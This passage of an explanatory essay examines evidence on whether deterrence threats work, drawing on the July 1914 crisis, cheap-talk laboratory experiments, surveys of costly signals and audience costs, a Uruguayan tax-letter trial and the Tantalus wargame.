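He finds the pattern in July 1914. Austrian leaders already expected Serbia to fight rather than accept their ultimatum, so its mobilisation, though a believable sign that it would fight, only confirmed their expectation. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought a continental war against Russia and France about as likely as a war confined to Austria and Serbia, and a war that also involved Britain less likely. Russia's military preparations soon convinced him that Russia would fight, but he responded by trying to put the blame for the war on Russia.

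German leaders doubted until 4 August 1914 that Britain would enter the war. Yet soon after a clear British warning reached Berlin on the night of 29 July, Bethmann twice cabled Vienna to urge restraint. He acted too late, but Britain's threat came closest to working, even though German leaders believed it less than any other.

In 1903, Germany used gunships to press Venezuela to pay its debts, expecting no resistance from the United States. President Theodore Roosevelt concentrated a large naval force in the Caribbean and had his diplomats issue veiled warnings. Germany accepted arbitration, although Fearon does not think the warnings were strong evidence that Roosevelt would go to war.

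These cases fit the argument, but Fearon chose them to illustrate it. The drop from 59% to 20% is also weaker support because the selection effect may account for only part of it. Lebow and Stein applied strict criteria for success as well as for intent. They first treated the Munich crisis of 1938 as including a partial success, then later counted it as a failure without explaining the change.

Some outcomes are hard to classify even with agreed standards. A deterrer may threaten war while forcing the smaller state it protects to give up territory. If the adversary accepts the territory and doesn't attack, whether the threat worked depends on how much more the adversary would have gained without it.

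### Estimating the effect of a threat from records

Even a record that included every prevented attack would still mix the effect of the threat with the effect of capability. An analyst who knows which deterrers were strong can separate the two by weighting by each type's share of all deterrers, as Vonk and colleagues recommend. In the earlier example, this weighting put the effect of a forced threat at 10 percentage points.

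Such an estimate may be very imprecise with real records. Only three of the 30 strong deterrers in the example stayed vague. One more attack on those three would raise the estimate for vague statements by 10 points, as much as the whole effect of the threat.

The calculation cannot be done if no weak deterrer has ever threatened explicitly, a problem statisticians call a positivity violation. Suppose the records show that adversaries attacked 10% of the strong deterrers that threatened explicitly. If allies now made all 100 deterrers do the same, adversaries would attack about three of the 30 strong ones, but the records don't show how many of the 70 weak ones they would attack. The overall attack rate could be anything from 3% to 73%, and more records of the same kind would not narrow the range.

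An analyst can fill the gap by assuming, for instance, that a threat reduces the risk by the same amount for weak and strong deterrers. That assumption is correct in the example, but the analyst could not confirm it from the records. Vonk and colleagues also mention asking experts for the missing probabilities, but the experts would also have no cases of weak deterrers making explicit threats to learn from.

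Because only strong deterrers make threats in a separating equilibrium, the adversary can infer strength from a threat, but an analyst cannot separate the threat's effect from the effect of the strength behind it.

The analyst may not know the deterrers' capability either. As in the costly-threat game, this does no harm if the adversary was equally ignorant, but it matters if the adversary had information the analyst lacks, such as a spy's report. In the example, an analyst who could not tell strong deterrers from weak ones might attribute the whole 30-point gap to the threats. The analyst therefore needs to find out how strong the adversary believed the deterrer was at the time, which may differ from how strong it really was.

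Among recorded crises, the deterrers that looked most likely to resist tend to have faced the most determined adversaries. Adjusting for capability does not remove this selection effect, which Fearon described. The analyst would also have to adjust for the adversaries' determination, which is at least as hard to observe as capability.

### Free threats in the laboratory

Experimenters avoid some of these problems by creating the disputes themselves. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, paid students according to how well they did in a deterrence game. Each deterrer met eight adversaries in turn. Each adversary chose whether to challenge and, if challenged, the deterrer chose whether to fight or concede. A third of the deterrers were resolved, meaning they earned more by fighting than by conceding. The others earned 160 by conceding and 70 by fighting. Adversaries did not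 know which type they faced, but they could see how the deterrer had responded to any earlier challenges.

The students played the game five times without messages. Tingley and Walter then let each deterrer tell the current adversary that it would fight or that it would not. No other adversary saw the message, and the deterrer faced no penalty for breaking its word. In theory, every deterrer should have threatened to fight, and every adversary should have ignored the threat.

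Deterrers threatened 91% of the time, but adversaries still responded to the threats. At the first meeting, 83% of adversaries challenged when there were no messages, compared with 38% after a threat. This comparison includes only 16 adversaries, but 14 of them challenged less often after a threat. If nobody had challenged the deterrer at the first meeting, threats also reduced challenges at the second, from 100% to 52%. After that, adversaries paid more attention to what the deterrer had done, and by the last few meetings they were slightly more likely to challenge after a threat.

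The threats revealed very little about the deterrer's type. With a 91% threat rate, receiving a threat would raise the probability of facing a resolved deterrer only from 33% to about 37%, even if every resolved deterrer threatened. But unresolved deterrers also fought more when they could send messages. On average, the same people fought at the first meeting about 16 percentage points more often, though this difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Adversaries therefore had some reason to take the threats seriously.

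Tingley and Walter suggest that a threat shows that the deterrer understands the game. In equilibrium, even deterrers who lack resolve fight early challengers to look tough to later ones, and adversaries who foresee this stay out. Without messages, the students played far from that equilibrium, and threats moved them towards it. Some deterrers may also have disliked lying or wanted to act consistently with what they had said.

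The deterrers chose their own messages, so the experiment did not test forced threats. This probably matters little for the main result, because so few deterrers declined to threaten. If 91% also threatened at the first meeting and adversaries challenged every deterrer who did not, the overall rate of challenges would still have been only about 44%. The order of the games is a more serious weakness. The game without messages always came first, so practice may explain some of the change, although Tingley and Walter found little sign of learning over the five earlier repetitions.

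Everyone knew about the messages before playing the second version, so the change resembles a pre-policy intervention. It allowed threats but did not require them. If a computer had chosen the threats and adversaries had known this, they would have had less reason to treat a threat as a sign of understanding or honesty.

Lang et al. (2023) directly compared chosen and assigned signals in games where groups competed for resources. Across four studies with 1,440 Americans, people who chose to send a costly signal of commitment were more cooperative, so groups of them would usually have beaten other groups. When the researchers assigned people to send the signal, it no longer identified the more cooperative people, because it revealed a willingness to cooperate but did not create it. Nobody was trying to deter an attack in these games, but the results raise the possibility that the students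 would not have become more willing to fight if someone else had chosen their threats.

Records of real disputes give less support to the idea that threats work when the sender loses nothing by making them. Tingley and Walter cite a 2005 study of militarised disputes from 1816 to 1993, in which Sartori found that diplomacy could change an adversary's mind only if the sender had already made its word credible by using force and bearing the losses. They also cite Clayton Thyne, who found in 2006 that negotiations in civil wars were more likely to fail when one side made hostile statements at no loss to itself. Selection could explain some of Thyne's result, because people may turn hostile when talks are already going badly.

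Most governments also know one another far better than the students did at their first meeting. Tingley and Walter suspect that leaders vary in skill as much as students do, so free threats could still work. But the effect faded quickly in the laboratory, which suggests that such threats would matter most when a new leader or weapon has made past behaviour a poor guide.

### Costly threats in games and surveys

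*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of costly signal to sunk costs and audience costs. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad. A government incurs reducible costs up front but can recover some or all of them by carrying out its threat. For example, President Kennedy's evacuation of military families from the American base at Guantánamo Bay in 1962 was disruptive, but it would have reduced losses if war had come.

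Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, which in Schelling's terms is compellence rather than deterrence. Each person read about one kind of cost, randomly set at 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely Country X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

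| Kind of cost | Average rating, cost 0 | Average rating, cost 2 | Average rating, cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Audience cost | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high cost made the threat more believable than no cost, though the increase for instalment costs could easily be due to chance. A low cost helped only if it was reducible. The other low-cost threats were slightly less believable than free ones, but those differences could also be due to chance. Quek links the pattern to Fearon's "all or nothing" argument, since a government that spends a little may reveal that it would not spend a lot.

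Comparisons between kinds of cost are less reliable. When the cost is zero, all four threats are the same in substance, but their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is larger than the effect of raising a sunk cost from 0 to 10, so the wording must have influenced the answers considerably.

Quek assigned the costs at random, but each respondent saw only one version and read that Country X had sent the signal. The design therefore resembles a case in which the sender is secretly forced to send a message. However, the respondents did not have to decide whether to give up the territory, and they lost nothing if they misjudged the threat.

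Quek had also run games in 2016 in which the players had money at stake. Free threats deterred 51% of the people who received them online and 56% in a laboratory at MIT, more than the theory predicts. Players to whom he had randomly given high resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, so paying was evidence of high resolve. Yet receivers were no more likely to give way when the sender had paid. The cost was only 2 on the ten-point scale, but in theory that was enough to separate the high-resolve players from the others. In the later survey, too, a sunk cost of that size did not make a threat more believable.

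In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon report a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament. Both sunk costs and audience costs influenced how these politicians judged a leader's resolve, as they did with the public. This is better evidence about governments than a survey of the public alone, but people's answers to a hypothetical question may not match how they would act with a war at stake. Politicians also do not always answer as the public does, as Schwartz and Horowitz found in Britain.

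### Do leaders pay for backing down?

Evidence about audience costs is subject to selection bias. Leaders who expect severe punishment for backing down will avoid threats they may have to abandon, so those who do back down tend to be the ones with the least to lose. Their experience will therefore understate what others would have suffered.

Michael Tomz avoided this problem in a 2007 study by asking Americans to judge fictional presidents. They disapproved more of a president who had threatened to repel an invader and then backed down than of one who had stayed out from the start. Tomz assigned the stories at random, so the difference did not depend on which presidents choose to bluff. But it isn't obvious how to translate a fall in approval into the payoffs of a deterrence game. In the first example from Sawada and colleagues, the penalty that prevented bluffing was about two-thirds of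 what the prize was worth to an unresolved deterrer. No survey shows whether a leader would regard a loss of approval as that serious.

Case studies test more directly whether audience costs influenced leaders' decisions. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and, as Quek notes, found little evidence that these costs were crucial in any of them. Surveys show that voters dislike a leader who backs down, but Trachtenberg's work gives reason to doubt that this dislike often determines what happens in a crisis.

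The domestic penalty for bluffing may also vary widely between countries. Fearon notes that in the autumn of 1990 it was hard to say whether Saddam Hussein would suffer at home for bluffing. The leader of a small state may even be applauded for standing up to a large one before backing down. An adversary that cannot judge the domestic penalty will learn little from a threat that relies on it.

### Letters from the tax office

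Tax authorities can test threats on people with real money at stake by choosing at random who receives a warning. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2023), by Marcelo Bérgolo and colleagues, reports a trial in which more than 20,000 firms in Uruguay were sent letters. Some letters included information about the chance of an audit and the penalties for evasion. This information led firms to pay more tax, but not in the way they would have if they had carefully weighed the risk against the gain. Bérgolo and colleagues concluded that the letters worked largely through fear.

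The same tax office sent every letter, so differences in capability cannot explain why some firms paid more. A firm also could not know that its letter had been chosen at random, which makes the trial a good test of a secretly forced message.

The tax-letter trial is a weaker test of threats between states. Firms already knew that the tax office could audit and fine them, so the trial measured the effect of a reminder when nobody doubted the sender's power. A government preparing for war can study its opponent for months and has advisers who will question a frightening message. Fear may therefore play a smaller part in its decision, although the trial gives no direct evidence of this.

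### A wargame that records the planned attack

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory that works on nuclear weapons, and the University of California, Berkeley, designed a wargame called Tantalus to observe deterrence. Three players lead imaginary countries, build up their mines, factories and infrastructure, and defend them against one another. A game lasts 12 to 18 rounds, according to Sandia's *Researchers develop a tantalizing method to study cyberdeterrence*. In each round, players plan an action, exchange threats, can revise their plans, and then carry them out. The game therefore records when a player plans an attack, receives a threat and changes course, which looks like successful deterrence.

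Booth and Reddie draw on 394 games with 1,090 players. Threats of nuclear retaliation were more likely than threats of cyber retaliation to make players change their plans, as the simple deterrence game predicts. Players planning a cyber attack were as easy to deter as those planning a conventional one. Yet players made far fewer threats to deter cyber attacks, as if they thought such attacks were inevitable. Booth and Reddie conclude that governments may be neglecting an effective way to deter cyber attacks.

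The players decided when to threaten, but Sandia Lab News (2024) reports that the researchers varied which threats different groups could make. Comparing groups gives better evidence than comparing individual threats, because players may save nuclear threats for the attacks they fear most.

Threats may not have caused every change of plan. Under the rules Booth and Reddie describe, players may reconsider after receiving a threat relevant to their plan. Some might have changed their minds anyway, and letting other players reconsider without a threat would show how many. This probably affects the comparison between cyber and conventional attacks less, since it could inflate the success rate for both.

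Tantalus also records only immediate deterrence. Players know their opponents may threaten them, so some may decide against an attack before writing down a plan. These players look the same in the data as those who never wanted to attack.
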